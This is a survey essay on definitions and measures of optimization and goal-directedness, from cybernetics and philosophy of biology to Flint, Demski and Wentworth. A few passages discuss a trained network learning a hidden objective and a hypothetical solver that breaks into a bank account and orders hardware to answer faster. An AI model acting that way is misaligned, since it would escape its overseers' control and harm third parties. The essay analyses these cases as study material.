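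*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) removes the arbitrary scale by fitting it to behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The measure uses the Boltzmann distribution whose α best predicts the mouse's choices. This distribution predicts them better than random guessing by 0.28 bits per decision. For a mouse that always runs to the cheese, the figure is 1 bit. Doubling the utilities halves the best-fitting α and leaves the measure unchanged.

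A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the same utilities predict its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign for such cases. Even so, they measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, not how much better the outcome is.

### Whether a ranking is enough

Altair has since moved away from utilities. In his *draft introduction to optimization*, he writes that the criterion is "emphatically not a utility function". On his account, optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, which doesn't have to specify how far apart the states are. Utilities belong to agents, which have to choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose five states rank A to E from worst to best. An agent may have to choose between one action with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another with a 40% chance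 of A and a 60% chance of E. It can't choose without deciding how much better E is than D. Gradient descent doesn't involve such choices, because it only moves in whichever direction lowers the error.

The difficulty is that the person measuring may face the choice even if the system doesn't. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that comparing systems with mixed results requires numbers, and the skippers show how far Altair's bits can depart from what anyone wants.

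The essay describes a similar problem that doesn't involve chance. A system passes through many states, and we have to decide which of them count. We could look only at the state at a fixed time, but then somebody has to choose the time. Ranks can't be averaged over the whole path, so we can only pick out a position in the ranking, such as the best, worst or median state. Suppose one garden is superb for a day and poor for the rest of the week, while another is fair all week. The first wins if we compare best days, and the second wins if we compare median or worst days. We could instead require that no state be worse than the one before it, but this would rule out digging up a lawn to plant something better.

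In a footnote to the essay, Altair answers that he never combines states over time, because once we know how good the later state is, the earlier ones no longer matter. If an agent cares that something happened, its memory of the event is part of the later state, and the ordering can take that into account. This works if the ordering covers the whole system, including the agent's mind, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rank only the states of the garden.

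Altair also says he works only with deterministic systems, each of which follows a single path. For these systems, we can tell from a ranking whether a state has improved. But a ranking isn't enough to determine which of two unreliable systems is the stronger optimizer, which is usually what people want from a measure of strength.

### Optimizers with adjustable power

Instead of calculating power from results, one can treat it as an input. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimizer as a rule that takes a power k (zero or any positive number), a function that assigns values to states, and a starting distribution that rules out no state. The rule returns a new distribution, and it must meet four conditions:

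1. At k = 0, the distribution doesn't change.
2. Raising k never lowers the expected value.
3. As k grows without limit, the probability of exceeding any given value below the highest possible one approaches 1.
4. As k grows without limit, the expected value approaches the highest possible value.

The last two conditions are equivalent if values have both an upper and a lower limit. Without an upper limit, an optimizer could put probability 1/k on a state worth k² and the rest on worthless states, for ever larger k. The expected value, k, would grow forever, although the result would almost always be worthless. Condition 3 excludes this. Without a lower limit, an optimizer could make good states ever more likely while putting a shrinking probability on ever worse disasters. Cross and colleagues describe the expected value as falling in this case, which condition 2 already forbids. But it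 could also stay level forever, and condition 4 excludes that.

Their main example uses the Boltzmann formula again, with k in place of α. Each state's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(k × value). They also describe a railway junction where an agent sets two switches. Both trains can go straight on (worth 0.9), either can make a needless turn (0.7 for one train and 0.4 for the other), or both can turn and crash (0). If all four states start out equally likely, the formula gives:

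| Power k | Both straight | One turns (0.7) | Other turns (0.4) | Crash | Expected value | Average optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.85 bits |
| 1 | 35% | 29% | 21% | 14% | 0.61 | 1.08 bits |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0.6% | 0.01% | 0.87 | 1.87 bits |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 2.00 bits |

At k = 1, the needless turn worth 0.7 becomes more likely than it was at the start. By k = 10, most of that probability has moved to the best state. Beyond k = 10, extra power improves the outcome by almost nothing, because there is hardly anything left to gain.

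The definition suits theorems about what happens as power grows, and Cross and colleagues use it to study agents that optimize an imperfect copy of human values. It is less useful for measuring a real system. If we double all the values and halve k, the Boltzmann formula gives the same probabilities, so k means nothing until we fix the scale of the values. Even then, k can't be compared across types of optimizer. An optimizer that picks the best state whenever k is above zero also meets all four conditions, and at k = 0.001 it outperforms a Boltzmann optimizer at k = 10.

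## Systems that converge on a target despite disturbance

The measures described so far are based on a system's results. An older approach uses the system's response to obstacles instead. A cat chasing a mouse will go around a chair, but a thrown stone won't correct its course. In the 1940s and 1950s, engineers, biologists and philosophers tried to turn this difference into a definition of purpose. Flint's 2020 definition of an optimizing system is in the same tradition and has many of the same problems.

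### Purpose as negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to recognize purpose from behaviour alone. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship meets this test, but a clock doesn't, because its hands aren't moving towards any final position, and neither does an ordinary gun, because it can just as well be fired at random.

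The torpedo works by negative feedback. Signals from the ship show how far off course the torpedo is, and it steers to reduce the error. If each correction removes half the error, a heading that is 10 degrees off becomes 5 degrees off, then 2.5. But if each correction is two and a half times the error, 10 degrees to the left becomes 15 to the right, then 22.5 to the left, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this overcorrection with the effects of disease in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

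"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) gives a slightly inconsistent account of purpose. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also has a category for purposeful behaviour without it. One example is a frog's strike at a fly, which ends too quickly for the frog to guide it by sight.

The philosopher Richard Taylor raised more serious objections in 1950. He argued that the words "may be interpreted" make the definition far too broad, because almost any event ends in some condition that correlates with something else. A clock that stops at midnight, for example, has reached a definite correlation in time with midnight. The definition also excludes searches for things that aren't there. Someone groping in a dark room for matches that another person has taken can't receive signals from the matches or end up in any relation to them, but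 the search is as purposeful as a successful one. Taylor thought that purpose requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that science has to recognize purpose from the act itself, and that if the word applies to animals, it must also apply to machines that behave the same way.

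### Directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff replaced feedback with a more general relation, which he called directive correlation. It involves four things:

- c, an earlier circumstance that affects both the system and its surroundings (Sommerhoff's term is "coenetic variable")
- R(c), the system's response
- E(c), the state of the environment at the time of the response
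- G, a goal condition that depends on both the response and the environment

The response is directively correlated with the environment if

G(R(c), E(c)) holds for every c in some range C,

while mismatched pairs, such as the response to one circumstance and the environment produced by another, fail. Sommerhoff also required the two to be independent, in the sense that any response could in principle have occurred with any state of the environment. The match then has to come from the way the system is set up.

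A gun that tracks aircraft is a good example. The 1943 paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

Suppose a plane flies straight across the gun's field of fire. The shell takes three seconds to arrive and destroys the plane if it passes within 10 metres. At v metres per second, the plane covers 3v metres while the shell is in the air, so the gun has to aim that far ahead. A tracker measures the plane's speed just before firing and sets the lead, the distance ahead of the plane at which the gun aims. Here c is the speed the tracker measures, E is the plane's speed at the moment of firing, R is the lead, and G is the condition that the lead is within 10 metres of 3v.

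If the tracker works for speeds from 80 to 150 metres per second, the lead varies from 240 to 450 metres. Swapping the leads for the slowest and fastest planes would make both shots miss by 210 metres. A gun with its lead fixed at 300 metres hits only planes flying at about 97 to 103 metres per second. Sommerhoff used the width of the range C to measure the degree of directive correlation. That width is 70 metres per second for the tracking gun. The fixed gun has no directive correlation, since its response never varies. The independence condition also holds for the tracking gun, because any lead could occur with any speed if the tracker were disconnected.

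Optimization power doesn't capture this distinction. A gun with a random lead between 240 and 450 metres would hit about one plane in ten, so with that baseline each hit scores about 3.4 bits. The fixed gun gets the same 3.4 bits for hitting a plane that happens to fly at 100 metres per second. To distinguish the guns, we have to consider what would have happened at other speeds.

Directive correlation doesn't require feedback during the action, since nothing corrects the shell after it leaves the gun. The concept therefore covers the frog's strike as well as the torpedo. The system can fail if the pilot speeds up after the tracker's last reading, because the environment then changes without a matching change in the response.

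### Goals that don't exist

The philosopher of science R. B. Braithwaite had a similar idea, which he called plasticity. A system in a given state might meet many different surroundings. Each leads to a different chain of events, and some of these chains reach the goal. The more varied the surroundings in which the system reaches the goal, the more plastic its behaviour. The idea is still in use, for example in Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, which builds a definition on Braithwaite's 1947 version.

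Sommerhoff's and Braithwaite's accounts both partly answer Taylor, because they require a goal to be reachable in a range of circumstances but not necessarily in the actual ones. The person in the dark room would have found the matches if they had been on the table, the shelf or the floor. This doesn't help with an alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone, since that search wouldn't succeed in any circumstances. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a further problem with the example of a cat waiting at an empty mousehole. The cat would catch a mouse if one came out, but it would also drink a bowl of cream if given one. Listing the circumstances in which the cat would get something therefore doesn't settle whether it is waiting for the mouse or the cream.

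Disturbing a system can sometimes show which of two results that usually occur together is its target. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses plankton that move up and down in the water every day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant. This behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit that accompanies the light level, such as avoiding predators. Constant light and that benefit occur together in ordinary conditions, and only the artificial light separates them.

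Another solution is to put the goal inside the system. On the view closest to Taylor's, a goal-directed system has a mental representation of what it wants, which can exist even if what it wants doesn't. Ernest Nagel, who did most to develop the behavioural account, objected that this can't explain a tadpole's development into a frog. The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed that an evolved program encodes the goal, mainly in the form of DNA. Nagel thought this was too broad, because the knee reflex is programmed but isn't directed at a goal. He also argued that we judge goals by watching behaviour, since we can't see the program. Okasha finds this last argument weak, because how we recognize that a system has a goal is a different question from what makes it have one.

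### The pendulum and the marble

For Nagel, the two signs of a goal are plasticity (the system can reach the goal from different starting points and along different paths) and persistence (it adjusts when something threatens to stop it). His main example is the system that keeps the blood about 90% water. When the level rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water, and the muscles change how fast they release it.

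A marble in a bowl passes both tests, since it reaches the bottom from any side and returns if pushed. A pendulum slowing to rest passes them too. Nagel refused to count these as goal-directed, because then nearly every process would qualify and the term would be useless. He therefore borrowed Sommerhoff's independence condition. The gun's lead and the plane's speed meet it because they can vary separately, but the marble fails it because the law of gravity ties the force on the marble to its position.

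Nagel never made it quite clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries five readings and finds a counterexample to each:

| What the condition requires | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Two independent variables affect the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
| Two independent forces restore the goal state | It admits a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet |
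| These two forces are also coordinated | It excludes the blood system, where kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood |
| The restoring force is independent of the disturbing force | It excludes most real goal-directed systems, which work by matching one to the other |
| The two are independent except where the system's own structure matches them | It admits the marble, since breaking the bowl ends the match |

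Nagel himself gave the last reading in reply to critics. He had in mind the governor of a steam engine, which links the engine's speed to the spread of two rotating arms. Removing the governor breaks this link, so the link isn't a law of nature. Bedau answers that the same is true of the bowl.

Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value. He also rejects the suggestion that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in it. On that view, an undiscovered animal would have no goals, and caring about a marble doesn't give the marble one. Okasha questions Nagel and Mayr's shared assumption that they knew which cases were goal-directed. Both tested their definitions against those cases, but if goal-directedness isn't a single natural category, no condition will fit all of them.

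### Guidance by an enclosing field

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, accept the ball in the bowl as goal-directed, though only minimally because it is so simple. In their theory, which McShea has developed since 2012, persistence and plasticity come from a field, a large structure that surrounds the moving thing and can direct it from almost any position. A sea turtle follows the earth's magnetic field back to the beach where it hatched, and if a current carries it off course, the field can still direct it from its new position.

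Some of Babcock and McShea's evidence comes from experiments in which researchers removed or changed the presumed field. Dung beetles use the Milky Way as a guide to roll dung away from the pile in a straight line. When researchers blocked the beetles' view of the sky with small shields, the beetles lost their way. In another experiment, researchers cut the head and tail off a flatworm and altered the electrical state of what remained. The worm grew a head at each end, and did so again after later cuts, although its genes hadn't changed. Babcock and McShea take this to mean that an electrical field in the body guides the cells. A field can be inside the animal because it only has to be outside the thing it guides.

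This accounts for some missing goals. A turtle can follow the magnetic field to a beach that a storm has washed away, because the field still exists. It helps less with the missing matches. Babcock and McShea also count wants and intentions as fields, so they can say that a desire guides the search, but this is close to what Taylor had already said. They admit that their idea of a field is permissive, but they think the usual idea of a mechanism is just as permissive. *Living systems are targeted* (2025), which challenges the theory, describes it as treating all systems as by-products of their relations to fields.

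### Flint's optimizing systems

The definition in *The ground of optimization* has no independence condition, feedback or field. It has four parts:

1. A configuration space, which contains every possible arrangement of the whole system, including whatever does the optimizing.
2. A basin of attraction, which is the set of starting arrangements under consideration.
3. A target set, which is small compared with the basin.
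4. A tendency to move from anywhere in the basin towards the target set, which continues after disturbances.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by using gradient descent to minimize (x² − 2)², starting at x = 1. At each step, it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from x. The first slope is −4, so the estimate moves to 1.004. After about 1,300 steps, the slope is nearly zero and the program stops at 1.41421356. If someone overwrites the estimate with 5 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 4.54 and it continues back down toward the square root of two. Other software generally crashes or gives a wrong answer when someone overwrites a variable it is using.

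The basin is smaller than the one Flint gives, which includes every number that the computer can store as the estimate. Estimates above 0 and up to about 15.8 lead to the square root of two. An estimate of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, which minimizes the function equally well. At exactly 0, the slope is zero and the program stops immediately. At 100, the first step lands near −3,900 and each further step overshoots by more. Finding out how large the basin is takes some work, even for a few lines of code.

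The second example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If someone takes down a few walls at night, the builders rebuild them the next day. If someone scrambles the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough, the builders no longer exist and the house doesn't get built.

Flint contrasts these cases with moving billiard balls and a satellite. If you shift one ball, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. If you nudge the satellite, it stays in its new orbit. Neither returns to its original course, so Flint doesn't count them as optimizing systems.

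Both exclusions depend on the choice of target. Friction brings the billiard balls to rest however you push them, and the states in which every ball is still are a tiny part of the table's possible states. With "all balls at rest" as the target, the table qualifies for much the same reason as the ball in the valley. A commenter pointed out that drag gradually pulls a satellite down to Earth, so it does converge on being wreckage. Flint's essay is inconsistent about the satellite, since a later passage gives it as an example of a system that loops through its target set. We can use the definition to test whether a system optimizes for a given target, but asking whether it optimizes at all is a much weaker test, because most systems that lose energy through friction will converge on something.

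### Robustness, duality and Filan's cases

Flint proposes describing optimizing systems by their robustness, their duality and how easily a small change gives them a new target (covered in a later section). Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. For example, a self-driving car can recover from being moved to another part of the road, but perhaps not from a change to critical bits of its computer's memory.

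Robustness to disturbance is hard to express as a single number. The robot can lift the ball over barriers, but it also adds weaknesses. Flipping one bit in its memory could disable it or make it push the ball uphill, while the ball alone has no memory to corrupt. If we counted the tiny changes that ruin each system, the ball alone would rank as more robust. To rank the ball and robot together above the ball alone, as Flint does, we have to say which disturbances are likely or important, and this requires something like the baseline distribution that Flint's definition was meant to avoid.

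A review published with the essay argues that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant. A basin is defined as the set of states from which the system reaches the target, so a push that leaves the system inside its basin cannot stop it from getting there. On this view, robustness is just the size and shape of the basin. This is right for a single push, but a system that is pushed repeatedly may never settle, like a marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking.

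Duality is the extent to which we can separate the part of a system that optimizes from the part it acts on. A tree has very little duality, even though its DNA might look like the optimizing part. Every cell has a copy of the DNA, damaging a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree. Flint suggests that in highly dualistic systems, such as a robot moving a vase, the optimizing part is often the fragile one. A commenter objected that a well-built AI could survive the loss of a server and still clearly be the part that optimizes. Flint agreed that duality is not a good test of whether a system contains something like an AI.

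Under this definition, a bottle of water closed with Filan's bottle cap is not an optimizing system with respect to where the water is. The cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring water in from outside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. The basin can't be widened to include all the arrangements of water in the room, because the water outside has no tendency to enter. A special cap that let molecules in but not out would turn the bottle into an optimizing system. That seems right, since such a cap would act as a pump and, like any pump, need a source of energy. The ordinary cap is still an optimizing system with respect to its own shape, because it springs back if you squeeze it slightly.

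Flint treats the liver as a necessary part of a larger system, the person together with the economy, that tends towards a high bank balance. A car needs its fuel pump in the same way. Filan replied in the comments that a liver does optimize for some things, such as stable body chemistry, but not for income.

Flint's definition can accommodate much of this if we apply it to smaller systems. A liver with its blood supply tends to restore certain chemical levels after a disturbance, but it doesn't tend to restore a bank balance. So we can ask which targets a part converges on in a given setting, even though we can't ask which part of the larger system is the optimizer.

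### Patterns in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) made the definition more precise by applying it to a very simple world, Conway's Game of Life. This world is an endless grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules determine everything that happens, and they don't separate an agent from its environment.

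Krakovna and Kumar therefore add the separation by hand. They place a pattern p, which plays the part of the agent, into a context c, which is the state of the rest of the grid. A property P is a set of grid states. They define robustness as follows:

p is robust for P within C if, for every context c in C, the grid that starts with p placed in c eventually reaches a state in P.

The basin of attraction is the largest set C for which this is true. Disturbances are part of the context, so testing how a pattern responds to a collision halfway through means adding something to the starting grid that will hit the pattern at that point.

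They compare four patterns with Flint's examples. A block, a square of four live cells, sits still like the bottle cap. A glider, which moves diagonally across the grid, is like the satellite, because a collision can redirect it and it won't return to its old path. An eater is like the ball in the valley, because it can absorb gliders that run into it and return to its original shape, leaving the rest of the grid empty. A hypothetical mobile eater is like the robot that helps the ball, because it would go looking for things to consume.

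A stronger optimizing system should have a larger C and a smaller P, but Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure either. Counting contexts doesn't work, because an eater and a block both have infinitely many contexts and a single target state. An eater can absorb a single glider that starts at any of infinitely many distances, leaving only the eater on the grid. A block also ends up alone on the grid if we add one live cell anywhere far away from it, because an isolated cell dies at the next step. Krakovna and Kumar noticed a version of this problem after publication. They had treated the empty grid as an optimizing system, then realized that by the same standard every finite pattern would be one.

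Other options they list include the number of live cells, the area those cells occupy, and the complexity of a set, roughly the length of the shortest program that describes it. Intuitively, the eater copes with more interesting contexts than the block does, and complexity might capture some of this. They didn't find a measure that was clearly correct.

### How small the target has to be

The obvious way to measure optimization in Flint's physical examples is to divide the number of states in the basin by the number in the target set and take the base-2 logarithm. The result equals the optimization power of reaching the target if the baseline makes every state in the basin equally likely. A rock that stays wherever you put it scores zero, because its target set is its whole basin.

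This measure reasonably gives a low score to systems that only tend towards disorder. A machine that keeps tossing 100 coins will soon have between 40 and 60 heads, wherever it starts, and will usually stay in that range. About 96% of all possible sequences of heads and tails are in that range, so the machine scores only 0.05 bits. A machine that turns every coin to heads would score 100 bits. Flint similarly argues that the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimizing system, because it tends towards disorder and nearly all possible arrangements are disordered.

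The score depends on how we describe the coins. If we record only the number of heads, the score rises to 2.3 bits, because 21 of the 101 possible outcomes are in the target range. The description also matters for a metal bar heated at one end. If we describe the bar by its temperature at each point, it moves from a huge variety of starting states to a single uniform temperature, but if we describe it by its atoms, it moves towards the kind of state that is by far the most common.

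Far more arrangements of an animal's atoms are dead than alive, and a commenter under *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* argued that this makes death too large a set of states to count as an optimization target. Flint treats death as leaving the basin of attraction. A tree dies when a disturbance pushes it so far that it no longer tends to grow.

Counting exact physical states causes a worse problem. In classical mechanics, a set of possible states of an isolated system keeps the same volume, measured over the particles' positions and speeds, as it evolves (Liouville's theorem). If every state in a basin ends up in the target set, the target set must therefore be at least as large as the basin. When the ball comes to rest, its energy turns into heat, and the differences between its possible starting points remain as differences in the motion of atoms. The target set looks small only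 if we ignore those atoms. Flint sometimes speaks of the configuration of "some part of the universe", which allows us to ignore them, but then someone has to choose the part.

The choice can also inflate the score. A program that sets a 64-bit number to zero reduces 2⁶⁴ possible starting values to a single value, so it scores 64 bits. A program that clears a million bits of memory in the same way scores a million bits, though it is hardly a more impressive optimizer.

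### Optimization as a matter of degree

Because Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, he does not need the condition Nagel looked for to exclude the ball in the valley. This approach may also answer Nagel's worry that a term is useless if it applies to nearly everything. Nearly everything has a temperature, and the word is useful because some things are hotter than others. But this defence needs a scale, and neither robustness nor the size of the target set has provided one that works across different kinds of system.

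Even without a scale, the definition can distinguish some cases that other measures can't. The heater that jams at full power had the same entropy and KL divergence as a perfect thermostat. Suppose the jammed heater keeps the room 20 degrees warmer than the air outside. When the outside temperature falls from 10°C to 0°C, the room cools from 30°C to 20°C. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps the room at 20°C at both outside temperatures, so it withstands a disturbance that the jammed heater doesn't.

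A thermostat miswired to hold a room at 35°C also passes this test. Bedau objects to behavioural definitions because they count a faulty system as aiming at the wrong goal, when we want to say that it is failing to reach the right one. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, a 2025 preprint, Barandiaran and Rama try to account for error within a similar framework. They treat goals as temporary attractors, and a mistake as a breakdown of coordination among an animal's goals and its patterns of perception and movement. Their main example is an error in infants, who find a toy several times in one place and then keep reaching there after watching someone hide it elsewhere. This account might work for infants, but a thermostat has only one target that its behaviour could conflict with.

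A different objection, raised in the review published with Flint's essay, is that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. According to the review, ignoring this would put pandemics and runaway global warming among the risks from "optimization" along with AI, although these need very different solutions.

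A target set also fits some goals badly. Flint's own example of making money has no final state, since a larger bank balance is always possible, and neither does the goal of traveling as fast as possible. Commenters suggested replacing the target set with a ranking of states, so that a system optimizes if it keeps moving up the ranking. Flint was sympathetic but worried that we can always invent a ranking that a given system climbs. Requiring the ranking to be simple might prevent this, but we would then need a measure of simplicity.

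Finally, the definition requires a process that takes time. Suppose a program minimizes (x − 3)² by setting the slope, 2(x − 3), equal to zero and solving for x, instead of taking small steps. It prints 3 without ever holding a rough estimate that someone could disturb. A textbook would call this optimization, but Flint's definition doesn't apply because the program follows no path toward the answer.

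## Selecting among options and controlling a single path

Flint's definition fits a thermostat better than it fits a program that computes an answer and prints it. A year earlier, Demski (2019) argued in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimization" for two different things. Selection tries and evaluates many candidates and outputs one of them. Control steers a single course of events, with no chance to try the alternatives.

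Demski's main example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. Suppose it has to find the shortest round trip for a van with ten deliveries. It puts the stops in a random order, calculates the length of the trip, swaps two stops and calculates the length again. It keeps any change that shortens the trip. It also keeps some that lengthen it, often at first and rarely later, so that it doesn't get stuck on a route that no single swap can improve. After thousands of tries it outputs one route, and testing the bad routes has used only computing time.

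The main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which steers by feedback, like the torpedo. It can't try several courses and keep the best. Each turn changes where the missile will be for the next one, and a bad enough turn puts the target out of reach. *Control vs Selection* (2024) describes a hypothetical selection version of a similar task, in which you search for the target using a device that can teleport you to any point in space and back.

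### What the target is small compared with

Yudkowsky's measure depends on how small a target the optimizer hits within a space of possibilities. Demski argues that selection and control involve different kinds of space.

The van's ten stops have 3,628,800 possible orders. A route and its reverse are equally long, so if there are no other ties, a random order has one chance in 1,814,400 of being the shortest, and finding the shortest scores 20.8 bits. This score assumes that all orders are equally likely, which is still a choice, but the stops determine the list of orders, so anyone can draw some at random and compare their lengths.

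The missile flies only once, so we can judge how small its target is only by considering flights that never happened. Suppose a missile would hit one time in four with its fins locked, and one time in a thousand with its fins moving at random. A hit then scores 2 bits against the first baseline and about 10 against the second. The missile's objective is also less clear than the annealing program's. The program contains a formula for the length of a trip, but a controller may contain nothing that represents a good result, so we have to infer its objective or pick one ourselves. Demski calls the measurement fairly objective for selection and very subjective for control.

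### Searching for a stated objective

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves.

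They wanted to separate what people have optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for. Like Filan, they worried that a trained network might run its own search, with a different objective. In their example, every door in the training mazes is red. A network trained to reach doors might instead learn to look for red things, and nobody would notice until it met a blue door.

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system has an objective in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick acts as if its objective were to do exactly what it does. Their definition excludes bricks, and it excludes the bottle cap because the cap's designer did the searching.

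It also excludes some much more capable systems. A thermostat stores a target temperature but never compares options. A plant achieves complex results in complex surroundings, though no part of it seems to store a target. A guided missile might predict where its target is going, but it does no search if it then calculates the correct turn from a formula. A chess program qualifies because it considers many moves and scores them. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before that stage.

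Hubinger and colleagues accept that plants don't count as optimizers, because plants only carry out rules that evolution selected for them. But they worry about systems that push consistently towards something unsafe, and they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Demski thinks a controller without internal search could still be badly misaligned, though it wouldn't plan a betrayal. He also thinks someone could invent a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and complicated feedback systems a high one, whether or not they search, but he doesn't propose one.

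### Looking for a criterion

Demski has no formal definition of the distinction. *Selection vs Control* tries three criteria and finds a difficulty with each.

The first criterion is perfect feedback. The annealing program gets the exact length of every route it tries, while the missile receives feedback on the outcome of its flight only when it is too late to change it. If evaluating options took no resources, a program could check them all and output the best. The more resources each evaluation takes, the fewer options the program can check, and in the limit it has to choose one using whatever information it has about the objective. By this criterion, the program that minimizes (x − 3)² by algebra is a controller.

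Selection and control can each have perfect or imperfect feedback. Many searches have imperfect feedback. A chess program, for example, can't calculate exactly how good a move is, because that would mean following every possible continuation to the end of the game. It looks some moves ahead and estimates the rest, and Demski still regards this as selection. Similarly, a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

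The second criterion is whether choices affect later choices. Trying one delivery route doesn't change the length of the others, but losing your queen changes what every later chess move can achieve. The multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, is a difficult case. You face a row of machines, each of which pays out at its own fixed rate, unknown to you. Pulling one lever doesn't affect the other machines, but Demski considers this a control problem because you keep the winnings and losses from every pull.

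Suppose one machine pays a coin 50% of the time and another pays 60% of the time. If you only have to name the better machine, you can test each one 50 times without caring how many coins you earn. If you are playing for the coins, the 50 pulls on the worse machine cost you 5 coins on average, so you have to balance learning which machine is better against earning coins.

This suggests a third criterion: whether only the final result matters ("offline") or every result along the way does ("online"). Gradient descent can run for a million steps before it produces anything useful, which is fine when only the final network matters. You wouldn't want to train a network that way on a live website, because its performance can drop sharply before it improves. This criterion puts the bandit on the control side, as Demski wants.

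This distinction, however, misclassifies natural selection, which is obviously selection in Demski's sense but seems much more online than offline. It never finishes and produces a final result, and a species whose members all fail to reproduce in one generation doesn't get another try. Demski thinks the third criterion is the best of the three but still misses something.

### Selection inside control, and control inside selection

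From its opponent's point of view, a chess program is a controller, because it plays one game and can't take back a move. But it chooses each move by searching, and Demski writes that search is the best way we know to build a powerful controller.

Such a program has two kinds of optimization power, one within its own model of chess and one in the actual game, and it can have the first without the second. If it picks the move it scores highest out of 32, that is 5 bits of optimization by its own scores, compared with a random choice. If a programming error makes it prefer losing positions, the move still counts as 5 bits by those scores, but the program keeps losing. Demski compares confusing the two kinds to confusing a map with the territory.

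Selection can also produce controllers. An engineer might train a network to steer a robot by running it many times in a simulator, and evolution selects among genes in real organisms.

Finally, a good search algorithm is itself a kind of controller. Suppose you want the highest of 1,000 points along a path over a hill with a single peak. Measuring every point takes 1,000 measurements. Measuring two neighbouring points in the middle shows you which way is up, so you can ignore the other half, and repeating this finds the peak in about 20 measurements. Both methods output the same point and score the same 10 bits, but the second is better because it steers the search. The algorithm can't recover the resources each measurement uses, and it has to hit a narrow target, which is to find the peak quickly. Some algorithms also build a model of the landscape to decide where to look next, and they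 could even search that model.

### Inside and outside

On one interpretation, selection describes what happens inside a system, while control describes only what the system achieves. Demski notes that we can look at most systems either way. Engineers who test a trained network on new data treat the training process as if it had one chance to get things right. A decision theorist who describes a person as choosing among possible acts treats a life that follows one path as a choice from a list. Selection and control may therefore be two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of system.

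Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, similarly distinguishes a system that solves a computational problem from one that optimizes its environment. In the discussion of the essay, Demski writes that this is pretty much the same distinction. One commenter rejects the distinction because a computer running a solver is also a physical object that changes its surroundings. Another replies that causing some change isn't the same as systematically bringing about a particular state.

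That reply seems right, but a solver can still act outside its box, depending on how its objective measures success. A commenter describes a program that looks for the fastest way to answer a question and judges speed by how soon the answer arrives. The fastest way might be to send out radio signals from the computer, get into a bank account and order better hardware. If the program estimated speed with a fixed formula instead, doing this would not improve the estimate.

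### Searching a map or the territory

Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, distinguishes searching through the options themselves from searching through a description of them. Suppose you have 1,000 rocks and want the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. With a balance scale, you can compare each rock with the reference, discard it if it is heavier, and otherwise compare it with the best rock so far. That takes up to 2,000 comparisons. Alternatively, you can weigh the rocks and the reference on a measuring scale, enter the numbers in a spreadsheet, and run the same algorithm on the spreadsheet.

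Making the spreadsheet takes work up front but saves work each time it is reused. With ten different reference weights, the balance needs up to 20,000 comparisons, while the measuring scale needs only 1,010 weighings. But the spreadsheet also adds sources of error, since the scale might drift, someone might mistype a number, or you might be unable to tell which rock a row refers to. A map can also be built with only a balance. Commenters pointed out that about 10,000 comparisons are enough to sort the rocks by weight, after which each new reference takes only about ten more. Wentworth had put the number at about half a million because he thought every pair of rocks would have to be compared.

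Wentworth thinks this is usually the better distinction, because possibilities that never happened exist only in a model. It classifies some cases differently from Demski's. Someone who puts every rock on the balance is selecting, but in the territory, and so is natural selection, which tests real organisms. Wentworth also says that an objectively defined search space exists only in a model. His own pile of rocks looks like a counterexample, since it contains a definite set of options whether or not anyone describes them.

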